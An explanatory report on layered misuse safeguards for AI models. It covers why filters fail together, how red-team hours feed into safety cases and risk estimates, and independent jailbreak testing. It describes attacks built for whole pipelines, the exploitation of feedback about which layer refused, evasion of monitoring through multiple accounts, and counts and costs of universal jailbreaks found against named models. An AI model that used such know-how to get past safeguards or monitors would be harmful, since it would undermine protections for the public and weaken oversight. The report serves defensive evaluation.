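Weak layers can add up to strong protection if they fail on different attacks. In tests, filters of the same kind often missed the same attacks, while filters that work on different principles had fewer misses in common. Adding a filter also tends to block more harmless requests, even when it doesn't improve protection.

### The multiplication argument

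The usual case for layering rests on a short calculation. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

ARI calculates that five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.001%, and notes that this assumes the layers fail independently. Bengio and colleagues say that layering flawed techniques can offer "much stronger protection", though they don't give a figure. Nuclear safety follows the same principle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that nuclear power plants need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment.

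ARI also calculates its figure as if every safeguard were a filter. Its layers include bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response, which do not stop a fixed percentage of requests and so cannot be included in the multiplication.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three filters for a shared reason, while each filter still misses 10% in total. Each filter then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks (5 out of every 95), and the share that gets past all three is

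0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

This is fifty times as much as with independent filters, but testing any one filter would give the same result as before. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%. Even a shared weakness that affected only one attack in a thousand would roughly double the original 0.1%.

Attackers also choose what they try, and they can reuse an attack that works. Someone who keeps trying unrelated attacks has an even chance of getting one through after about 14 attempts if 5% succeed, or about 690 if 0.1% do.

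### Why layers fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for two layers that check the same input:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if two equally good layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and ρ is 0.4, 4.6% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 1% if the misses were unrelated.

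Similar training is one source of correlated failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent study of programs written by twelve AI models found the same pattern. Combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have given, though diversity did help.

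The same problem arises when a company builds all its filters from one family of models and trains them on examples generated from one set of written rules. If the rules leave out a dangerous subject, or the examples leave out a way of disguising harmful requests, every filter may have the same gap.

Layers can also fail together when the system gives attackers feedback. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 30 tries. Similarly, a system that reveals which layer refused a request helps an attacker work on one layer at a time. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional attacks on a test pipeline never succeeded on a set of weapons questions, while attacks designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

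The researchers built the pipeline from open models, probably much smaller than those that companies use, so the 71% figure does not apply to commercial systems. But they also let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real product could, which should have made the pipeline harder to beat.

### Two judges compared with a judge and a list of rules

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication argument directly on a related problem. The test used five checks on AI agents, which can delete a company's database with a single command. Four of the checks were language models that judged each proposed action, and the fifth was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. Yang ran them on 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

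| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for two judges is close to the invented example in which the layers share a weakness. Depending on the pair, two judges gave as much protection as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and a judge gave as much as 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek missed many of the same actions that the American models missed.

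Yang also compared how much the rules and a fourth judge each added to a group of three judges. Across the four possible groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the figures fall to 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge.

A layer can be independent and still weak. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud computing and other subjects they did not cover. When Yang added a set of cloud rules, the rule layer's overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but a group of three judges had also caught every additional action it caught. A company that tested only the rule layer would have seen an improvement, even though the rules and judges together caught no more harmful actions than before.

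Nobody tried to evade the checks in this study, and an attacker who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them. On a collection from another research team, the rules' misses also overlapped more with the judges' misses than in the main data. Yang therefore claims only that the main data showed no detectable link between the two sets of misses, not that they are independent.

### Filters that look at different things

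Filters against misuse also seem to complement each other better when they examine different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts. A probe of the model's internal states paired with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did, and used less compute. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the text classifiers, so filters can make different errors even when their training data is similar.

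The comparison makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each filter's weight using the same exchanges on which they tested the pair. The exchanges were also recordings, so nobody could adapt to the new combination.

Google DeepMind got a similar result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe passed an exchange to a language model only when the probe's result was inconclusive. Together they missed fewer harmful exchanges than the language model alone, even though fewer than 10% of exchanges reached the language model. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed against the use of its models for cyberattacks.

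But probes do not always add protection. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, their value depended on both the attack and the model. On a small open model, one probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the prompts that an automated attacker had refined. On a second model, which refused more readily, the same type of probe blocked 49% of the refined prompts.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend screening this reasoning as well as the request and the answer. A model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can help, so its reasoning may reveal the request's real meaning. Timm and colleagues expect longer reasoning to give a monitor more chances to notice a problem, but they did not measure how much such a monitor adds to the other filters.

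Diversity may also matter less as individual monitors improve. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) describes earlier work on monitors that look for sabotage in code. In that work, mixed groups of weaker monitors usually beat one moderately stronger monitor but did not consistently beat a much stronger one.

### Seven safeguards, alone and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, in selected pairs and all together, using 100 harmful prompts and automated attacks that took each defence into account. The safeguards included a guard model (a language model trained to classify requests and answers), two probes, two simple text filters and an instruction that encourages the protected model to refuse.

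They also counted how often the system refused 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to one of the harmful ones.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six other safeguards together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided almost all the protection. Adding the other six layers raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. Successful attacks fell from 3% to 2%, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

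Without the guard model, the best of the six safeguards let 65% of attacks succeed. Based on their individual results, the six together should have lowered this to 47%, but they lowered it only to 57%, less than half the expected improvement. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Much of the overlap between the six safeguards came from the prompts. Some harmful requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, and others were hard. After the researchers adjusted for how readily the unprotected model answered each prompt, the average correlation fell by 71%. Two safeguards can therefore fail on the same prompts even if their designs have nothing in common.

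The main model and most of the safeguards were much weaker than those that leading companies use, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. Dependence on one good layer is a more general worry. Under a second kind of attack, the guard model let 19% through instead of 3%, and the other safeguards had shown little ability to catch what it missed.

### How false positives add up

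When any filter can block a request, a harmless request has to pass all of them. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

A company that will accept only 1% in total has to set each of its three filters to flag about 0.33%. Each filter then misses more attacks, which reduces the benefit of having three.

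Alternatively, the company could block a request only when at least two filters flag it. The table compares the two rules for three filters that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed if filters are independent | Attacks missed if 5% defeat every filter | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one filter objects | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3% |
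| At least two object | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two filters, rather than one, to flag a request before blocking it lets through 28 times as many attacks if the filters are independent. If they share a weakness, the stricter requirement lets through only slightly more attacks and prevents nearly all the false positives. The company therefore needs to know how often the filters miss the same attacks before it can choose a sensible rule.

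But overlap lowers the total false positive rate. If all three filters wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless requests, the total stays at 1%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate tests of their seven safeguards, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% they would have expected if the errors were independent.

But the complete system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the complete system refused 398.

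### Making a shared failure less likely

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that an attacker cannot tell which layer blocked the request. They also advise companies against using publicly available models as filters, since attackers could practise on their own copies.

Hiding the source of a refusal helps only partly. In a version of the test without that feedback, attacks still succeeded 33% of the time. Hiding the source also makes it harder for legitimate users to learn why the system refused them and how they might rephrase a harmless question.

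Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, and compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after one engine fails. The comparison holds if the engines fail for separate reasons, but contaminated fuel can stop them all. Yang addresses this problem more directly, advising companies to choose layers that work in different ways and then measure what the combined system misses.

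### Layers that get more than one chance

A filter has to stop an attack as it happens. Monitoring can miss most individual requests and still be useful if the attacker has to keep coming back. Suppose he needs 50 answers and each carries a 2% risk of detection. The probability that he gets all 50 unnoticed is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

A filter that caught only 2% of harmful requests would be nearly worthless, but a monitor with the same detection rate would have a 64% chance of detecting this attacker. It would have a 98% chance of missing someone who needed only one answer.

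Good filters also make monitoring more effective, because they force attackers to make more attempts. If each failed attempt has the same 2% chance of being detected, an attacker who makes 690 attempts to find a jailbreak will almost certainly be detected. If the filters share a weakness and the attacker needs only 14 attempts, the chance of going undetected is 75%.

This calculation can overstate the protection if the attacker uses several accounts or works quickly. If he spreads 50 requests over ten new accounts, the company still has a 64% chance of noticing at least one of them. But he can expect to lose only about one account, and can continue with the others unless the company connects them. If he works quickly, he may also have all 50 answers before the company reviews any of them.

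Bug bounties and threat intelligence can reveal a weakness that filters share, which another similar filter would miss. But they cannot help against a jailbreak while it stays private, and the monitor may not recognise it either.

The 2% risk may then be an average across attackers who face very different risks. Suppose half of attackers use a known jailbreak and face a 4% risk of detection on each answer, while the other half use a private jailbreak that the monitor never detects. The average risk is still 2%, but 56% of attackers now get all 50 answers unnoticed, including everyone with a private jailbreak.

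## How can a developer test all the layers together?

A developer can pay skilled people to attack the complete system, record how many hours they need to succeed, and estimate how many would-be attackers would give up sooner. This measures filters, bans and patches in the same unit, the attacker's time. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about attackers, and the effect of some layers, especially threat intelligence, is hard to measure this way.

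### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If a company's policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
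2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful answers, some keep people from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red teams, existing sets of test prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since a new jailbreak can make earlier results obsolete.
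5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. Outside experts should review this justification, and the developer may publish a redacted version.

The first step determines how to interpret later results. A filter that takes 50 hours to bypass might meet a requirement about novices but fail one about criminal groups. The process does not cover theft of the model.

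These steps don't specify how good a result has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers need thresholds before they can use test results to make release decisions. It points to a worked example that the institute's researchers wrote with colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere.

### From hours of attack to a curve

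*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the five steps to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The attackers in this one have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

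Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would need to ask during the project. Red teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards.

For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against hours spent. With a universal jailbreak, the curve would stay flat while the red teamer searched for it, then rise steeply. If every request needs its own jailbreak, the curve climbs slowly throughout. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 fell in between, because people who had already gotten answers to seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it has tested.

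Clymer and colleagues want the test to err on the side of making the attack too easy. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, reword them as they like, see their scores and try again. They can also use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A real novice has to ask questions in the order the project requires, without being told which answers are right.

The developer also has to decide how much the red teamers should know about the answers. Keeping the answers secret and penalising wrong submissions is most realistic, because a novice who follows bad instructions also loses time. But in a test that runs for months, red teamers see the same questions again. They may also find the answers online if the developer uses harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions. Clymer and colleagues keep the answers secret but allow repeated submissions without a penalty.

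The developer in the example also gives red teamers a financial reason to succeed. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, and bounty participants earn money only when they succeed. The red teamers own no shares in the company, since a successful attack could delay a release and cost shareholders money. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, partly to keep the others from losing interest.

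### Counting bans as time

Account bans are awkward to include in the same test because a red teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks, and the results become more erratic. So in the example, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers whenever it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores.

To work out how much time to add, a separate team tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust the result to account for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The developer needs to repeat this test only when the identity checks change.

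Clymer and colleagues give no figures for bans, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a red teamer gets all the answers after 40 hours of attack, by which point the system would have banned him six times. If a new account takes five hours to obtain, the total is

40 + (6 × 5) = 70 hours

The penalty gives red teamers a reason to look for methods that don't trigger bans. A jailbreak that takes 60 hours to develop and never triggers a ban beats one that takes less time to develop but totals 70 hours once the penalty is added. Without the penalty, red teamers would have no reason to look for the slower jailbreak, and the developer would think its safeguards were stronger than they are.

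An organised attacker may lose less than five hours per ban. The people who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities already had replacement accounts ready. If a new account takes half an hour, the six bans add only three hours, and the total is 43 hours.

The timing of patches also needs correcting. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered before the next patch, but the experts in the example judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

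Daily patches are ambitious, since Anthropic says it often needs one to ten days. If a fix takes ten days, a novice who can use three answers a day gets 30 answers from one jailbreak. Anthropic expects a weapons project to need dozens of answers, so an attacker could get many of them during a single slow fix.

### How hours become an estimate of risk

Seventy hours of extra work might put off almost everyone or hardly anyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore use an uplift model, which compares the risk if the developer releases the protected assistant with the risk if it releases nothing. In either case, the yearly risk is

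*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected harm from each success. *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that a novice who spends *t* hours succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over novices willing to spend different amounts of time. Uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* without any assistant.

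The red team's result changes *p*(*t*). If a novice makes *Q* requests an hour to an unprotected model, *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* hours. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) hours, the time it takes to get around them for *r* requests. He makes the same progress as before, but later:

*p*ₚᵣₒₜₑcₜₑd(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤₙₚᵣₒₜₑcₜₑd(*r*/*Q*)

To continue the invented example, suppose a project needs 40 requests and takes 100 hours with an unprotected model, 170 hours with a safeguarded model, and 300 hours without an AI model. Suppose also that the share of novices willing to work for at least *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/100), so it falls by 63% with every additional 100 hours.

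| Situation | Hours needed | Novices who persist, of 100 | Increase compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 37 | 32 |
| Safeguards, leaving out bans | 140 | 25 | 20 |
| Safeguards, including bans | 170 | 18 | 13 |

The safeguards cut the number who persist from 37 to 18. If the developer had tested only the filters, it would have expected 25. If replacement accounts were easy to get and the total were 43 hours, the number would be 24, so the bans would add almost nothing to the filters' effect.

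The developer then compares the result with its risk threshold. Suppose 20 novices start a project each year, 1% of those who persist succeed, and the developer will accept one additional success every 50 years. The protected assistant adds about 0.027 successes a year, or one every 38 years, so the developer should not release it yet. To meet the threshold, the developer would need safeguards that delay an attacker by about 90 hours instead of 70. If the delay exceeded 200 hours, novices would be better off without the assistant.

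A target like this is more useful to engineers than an instruction to strengthen the filters. They could reach it by improving the filters, making new accounts harder to get, or detecting attacks sooner so that the system bans people more often.

### Testing after release

Once a model is public, far more people attack it than any red team could include. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps testing, for example through a bug bounty set up like the original test. Red teamers get months to look for new methods and may search the internet for other people's jailbreaks. The developer feeds each new result into the uplift model. If the uplift model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

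The researchers use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears that nobody can fix. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because the novices need time to use the answers, so the developer can still restrict access before then.

Both figures depend on the example. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days. They leave fast attacks as an open problem, so their method doesn't cover many cyberattacks. They also suggest that developers hold drills before release to learn how quickly they can respond.

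The safety case combines all this into one argument. The developer has to show that helping novices along the chosen route is the only way the model could raise risk above the threshold, and that its tests do not overestimate the safeguards. It must also show that it can respond within a month and will keep the safeguards in place. If any of these claims is wrong, the argument fails even if the red-team result is good.

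### Anthropic's seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic made a different kind of argument for Claude Opus 4 in the same month, May 2025, because it had no solid statistics for estimating the risk of catastrophe. It described seven ways an attacker might still get sustained help with a weapon and explained which safeguards should stop each one. The last column of the table lists ways a developer could test those safeguards.

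| Route | Safeguards meant to stop it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Use a public universal jailbreak | Filters make one hard to find; bounties, threat intelligence and quick fixes limit how long it works | Hours red teamers need; days a jailbreak stays public |
| Find a private universal jailbreak | The same filters; other people looking for jailbreaks are likely to find and report it first | How often separate teams find the same jailbreak |
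| Buy a private jailbreak | The same, plus the bounty, which gives buyers and sellers a reason to report it | Black-market prices compared with rewards |
| Exploit a trusted customer's exemption | Vetting, security requirements, monitoring of use and searches for leaked keys | Applications from invented organisations |
| Steal the model's weights | Security controls on the weights | Simulated break-ins |
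| Use a copy that another thief has released | The same controls, plus action to shut the copy down | Simulated break-ins; a drill for taking a copy offline |
| Ask only harmless-looking questions | Filters designed to recognise such attempts | Red teamers who may ask nothing openly harmful |

Anthropic considered the first route by far the most likely and the other six unlikely. This way of arguing makes gaps easy to see. For example, Clymer and colleagues' model does not cover stolen weights, since a thief with a copy can avoid the filters entirely. A reader can also reject one of Anthropic's reasons without reworking a calculation.

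But even if each route is unlikely to be open, the chance that at least one is open could be much higher. If each of the six less likely routes independently has a 5% chance of being open to a determined attacker, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total is only about 0.6%. Anthropic gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether "unlikely" means 5% or 0.1%.

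The evidence for the seven routes is also uneven. The test results in the published report all concern the filters and how quickly Anthropic can retrain them. For exemptions and stolen weights, the report describes procedures and controls but gives no results from attempts to defeat them. The more detailed internal version may include some of that evidence.

### What replaced the 2025 report

The Responsible Scaling Policy required the 2025 report. Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy as its rules for managing dangerous capabilities and completely rewrote it in February 2026. The new version calls for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a published list of safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on all the company's deployed models. The Risk Reports now include the material on safeguards.

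Anthropic's new policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the policy's basic design and concludes that it ultimately rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

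In February 2026, in its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic again argued route by route, now covering eight routes, one of them redacted. It had previously called exploiting a trusted customer's exemption "unlikely" and now called it "unlikely, though not implausible". It also expected to grant more exemptions over time. Since November 2025 it had granted them only to the individual employees who needed them, rather than to whole organisations, which leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to exploit.

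Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk, but the February report describes the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in words, as "very low but not negligible". The next report, published on 14 August according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), changed February's rating from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi doubts that these terms have strict definitions. Without such definitions, an outsider cannot tell how much more risk Anthropic now sees, or which new fact would move the rating to "medium".

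He also finds it odd that the August report doesn't include cyberattacks among its main threats. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June was about cyber filters, so the company's main published argument about risk largely leaves out the safeguards that caused the company the most trouble that summer.

An April 2026 policy change lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the reviewers. According to thezvi, it had not requested a review of the August report. The AI Security Institute recommends this kind of scrutiny in its fifth step, and an outside review would be particularly useful where the public version is redacted.

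### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI bases its public claims for GPT-6 Astra on restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber functions and on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says is easier to jailbreak. Restricting access is a sensible response to fast attacks, for which Clymer and colleagues offer no solution. But the comparison with an older model does not show how much risk remains. For example, if a jailbreak took 20 hours on the old model and takes 60 on the new one, 60 hours may still be too few because the new model is more capable.

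### Whether red teamers resemble attackers

For Clymer and colleagues, red teamers can behave differently from novices as long as they are better at getting past the safeguards, because the estimate then errs on the side of caution. Red teamers are plausibly better when the developer hires specialists and pays them well.

A small team may miss jailbreaks that a large crowd would find. Suppose a certain jailbreak takes an average of 500 hours of searching to find, with luck playing a large part. Ten red teamers who work 40 hours each have a 55% chance of finding it. A thousand hobbyists who spend five hours each are almost certain to find it, and if one of them publishes it, a novice can get it with a search engine. The safety case therefore depends on continued testing after release, because results from before launch are weak evidence of what the public will find.

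The requests may also be a poor sample of what an attacker would ask. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty work on eight biological questions, while the attacker the company is concerned about needs dozens of answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, because someone who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest.

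The test does not cover some attackers, such as a criminal group with hundreds of thousands of dollars or a state-supported biologist, because they are not novices. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of user. A developer worried about them would need a different red team, set of requests and estimate of how long an attacker will keep trying.

The tested system also has to match the one people use. Clymer and colleagues include this as a separate claim in the safety case. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters that The Next Web reported shows why, because red teamers could not have found it by attacking a copy of the model with working filters.

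### How much depends on expert judgement

Clymer and colleagues' outline uses expert judgement as evidence at seven points. Experts decide which routes to harm matter, whether the requests are representative and how many answers a novice can use in a day. They also estimate how many attempts there will be, how much harm each success would cause and how much time people are prepared to spend.

The last of these estimates can matter more than everything the red team measured. In the invented example, the average novice would give up after 100 hours, and 70 hours of delay halved the number who persisted. The same delay would stop far fewer people if they were more patient.

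| Average time before giving up | Reduction in novices who persist |
|---|---|
| 25 hours | 94% |
| 100 hours | 50% |
| 400 hours | 16% |

Nobody has good data for choosing between these rows. Attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare, so past cases reveal little about how long people would persist with an AI model's help.

The chance of success is just as hard to establish. The best evidence comes from trials such as one Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4, in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. But all the participants made critical mistakes. A score two and a half times as high does not mean a real attempt is two and a half times as likely to succeed, and Anthropic says such results are hard to translate into real-world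 risk.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. A developer can choose cautious values for each input, but the caution compounds. Doubling each of five estimates that are multiplied together makes the final figure 32 times as high. The researchers warn that such a cautious model could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

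The method is therefore more convincing for comparing safeguards than for proving that the risk is low. To find out whether better filters or stricter identity checks would deter more attackers, a developer doesn't need to estimate how many attacks to expect each year or how much harm they would do, because those numbers are the same in both cases. The developer would need all of those estimates to support a claim that a model adds less than one successful attack in 50 years.

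### How to score monitoring and threat intelligence

A developer can score its filters by the share of attacks they stop. Monitoring and threat intelligence are harder to score, because the developer rarely knows how many attacks or jailbreaks it has missed. To measure them, it can create test cases where it already knows what there is to find.

| Layer | Possible test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
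| Offline monitoring | Run the monitor on bounty traffic, or plant known jailbreaks in ordinary traffic, and count how many it notices | Attackers who hide better than the participants |
| Threat intelligence | Post an old, repaired jailbreak or a fake API key in a forum and time how long the contractors take to report it | Forums that neither the developer nor its contractors can enter |
| Bug bounty | Have a separate team search at the same time and compare the findings | Jailbreaks that both groups overlook |
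| Rapid response | Hold an unannounced drill and time the release of the fix | Flaws that need a new design |
| Coverage | Send the same test prompts to every product and platform | Platforms missing from the developer's list |

Bounty traffic, which Anthropic planned to use for this, is the most convenient source of known attacks, but it may include too few of the most serious jailbreaks to show how reliably the monitor detects them. If participants find only four universal jailbreaks and the monitor notices all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, since a monitor with that rate would catch all four about 5% of the time. Planted examples allow a much larger test, but they measure only how well the monitor recognises methods the developer already knows.

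Participants also have to try to stay hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty required this, and Clymer and colleagues add hours for each ban, which has a similar effect. Without such a rule, the monitor is tested on people who have no reason to look innocent, and its score will be too high.

How quickly a monitor detects attacks matters as much as the share it detects. A monitor that catches nine in ten attackers after six weeks may do less good than one that catches half of them on the second day, because after six weeks the attackers may already have most of their answers.

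Threat intelligence is harder to score because a lack of reports is ambiguous. Anthropic's contractors, for example, reported no jailbreaks from private forums, which could mean either that there were none or that the contractors missed them. Planting a jailbreak on a forum and checking whether the contractors report it would help to distinguish these explanations. The planted jailbreak must no longer work on any company's model, or the test could help an attacker.

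A developer could also compare how quickly its contractors and its red team find public jailbreaks, since both search the same public sources in Clymer and colleagues' design. If the red team regularly finds jailbreaks days before the contractors report them, the contractors are too slow.

A developer can also compare two independent searches to estimate roughly how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. Suppose an internal team finds 10 jailbreaks, bounty participants find 8, and 4 are the same. The participants found 4 of the internal team's 10, or 40%, so their 8 are probably about 40% of the total. That suggests about 20 jailbreaks, about 6 of which neither group has found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

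According to thezvi, Anthropic's August Risk Report sets a goal of making the company's internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic could measure its progress if it counted both groups' findings in the same way.

Developers currently use few of these scores. A technical report from GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover all the layers, which include access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that companies report results for each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for all the layers into a judgement about which attackers a deployment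 can withstand.

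## What do independent tests of deployed models show?

Independent testers have found that misuse safeguards differ widely between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two and none on the other two. Specialists with time to adapt their attacks have broken better-protected models too.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

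For the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tried 1,000 combinations that software assembled at random and another 500 that one experienced red teamer chose.

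The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, it started with eight requests per domain and dropped any combination that got answers to fewer than four. The rest had to succeed on half of 24 new requests, then on at least 75% of all 72. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last stage in at least one domain.

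FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Random combinations that worked, of 1,000 | Expert's combinations that worked, of 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
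| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The totals overstate the number of separate weaknesses because many combinations share their most effective techniques. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

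In a separate test by the security company F5, the same two models entered the leaderboard at opposite ends in August 2026, with Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, 2026). A month earlier, F5 Labs (2026) had found that the latest flagship models were fairly close in capability, but their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3.

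Such rankings can change quickly. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.

### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok is an average, the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and then checks the promising ones on about 100 requests. Outside biology, the estimate is $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini.

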